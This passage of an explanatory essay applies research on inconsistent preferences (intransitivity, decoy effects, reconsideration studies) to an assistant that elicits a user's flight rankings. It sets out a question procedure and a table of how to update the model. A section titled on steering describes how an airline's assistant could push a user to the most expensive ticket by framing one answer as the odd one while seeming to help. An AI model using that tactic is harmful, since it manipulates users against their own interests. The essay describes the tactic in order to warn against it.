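Much of the disagreement between the two experiments comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had selected the axiom, which leaves out those most likely to reject it. Herweg and colleagues included everyone, but they counted anyone who rejected an axiom at the start and never changed an answer as an intentional violator, even if that person didn't think about it again. Herweg and colleagues also note that Slovic and Tversky's experiment had only 29 participants and no real payments, though recent experiments confirmed its result.

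These results don't support one default for every axiom. People seem more willing to correct violations of transitivity than of independence, but some reject transitivity too, so the assistant has to ask its own user whether a violation is a mistake.

### Asking which answer to change

The simplest method is to give people time to reconsider without mentioning any axiom. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2023) found that people often quickly chose the option a decoy was meant to promote, then changed their choice. When they had enough time and incentives, this attraction effect fell to zero in one experiment and to about a third of its peak in another. It remained large when the two main options were equally valuable, but the choice between them then matters little to the person.

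If the conflict remains, the assistant can adapt a procedure from Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, then showed them their conflicting choices. For the flight user, the procedure would be:

1. Show the three answers together in neutral words, such as "You chose J over H, K over J, and H over K."
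2. Ask whether the user wants to change any of them. Make "neither" as easy to choose as any other answer when two answers conflict, and "none" when three do. Also offer "I don't want to rank these."
3. If the user changes an answer, show the new ranking and ask them to confirm it.
4. Ask why they changed or kept their answers.
5. Record the original answers, the reply, the reason and the date.

How the model should change depends on why the user leaves an inconsistency unresolved. When participants in a study by Benjamin and colleagues kept two conflicting answers, 57 percent of their explanations were that the situations were different enough to justify different answers, and 25 percent were that some options were equally good. When their choices formed a circle and they declined to rank the options, 46 percent of their explanations were that they didn't know what they preferred, and 15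 percent were that the options were equally good.

| User's reply | Change to the model |
|---|---|
| "I made a mistake" | Fit the corrected answer and keep the old one for estimating the error rate |
| "The situations are different" | Ask what differs and add it as an attribute or a type of trip |
| "They are equally good" | Record a tie |
| "I don't know which I prefer" | Use a range of weights and let the user choose |
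| "I want to keep all three answers" | Score pairs, and never swap tickets automatically |
| No reply | Leave the model alone and don't treat silence as approval |

Benjamin and colleagues also showed participants pairs of choices that already agreed. Students who took part in both sessions revised only 1.9 percent of these, compared with 46.0 percent of conflicting pairs. This suggests they weren't changing answers merely because someone asked. An assistant can include a few pairs that already agree to see whether its own questions are pushing the user to change answers.

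### Steering and false consistency

By choosing which answer to question, an assistant can determine which ticket the user buys. If the user reverses "J over H", H comes first, at $240. Reversing "K over J" puts J first, at $220, and reversing "H over K" puts K first, at $200. An airline's assistant could therefore sell the most expensive ticket, while appearing to help, by describing "J over H" as the odd answer. The assistant should show all three answers in random order and not suggest a correction.

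Forcing the user to answer can also make someone with incomplete preferences look irrational, as Benavoli and colleagues showed. A system that is too certain of what such a person wants then has less reason to defer to them. Letting the user answer "neither" reduces this risk.

Even careful questions may change preferences. Benjamin and colleagues asked students why they had revised their choices. In 46 percent of the explanations, students said their first choice was a mistake, but in 38 percent they said answering the questions had changed what they wanted. The second explanation could mean that they had thought more carefully, or that the procedure had created a preference they didn't have before.

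Corrected answers will also fit a single ranking better simply because the user has removed the conflicts, so the assistant should test its model on new choices. In the first session of Benjamin and colleagues' study, reconsideration reduced the average number of circles per student from 1.1 to 0.1. When 237 of the students returned two to four weeks later, the average was back up to 0.8 at the start of the session.

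The students' reconsidered choices were only slightly more stable than their initial ones. Agreement between the two sessions was 68.1 percent for initial choices and 72.2 percent for reconsidered choices. Among students who saw the same amounts of money in both sessions, the figures were 72.5 and 77.7 percent. Most of the consistency that people gain in one sitting may therefore be temporary. The assistant should ask about the same flights again before a later trip, and if the user returns to the original answer, it should treat the correction as doubtful.
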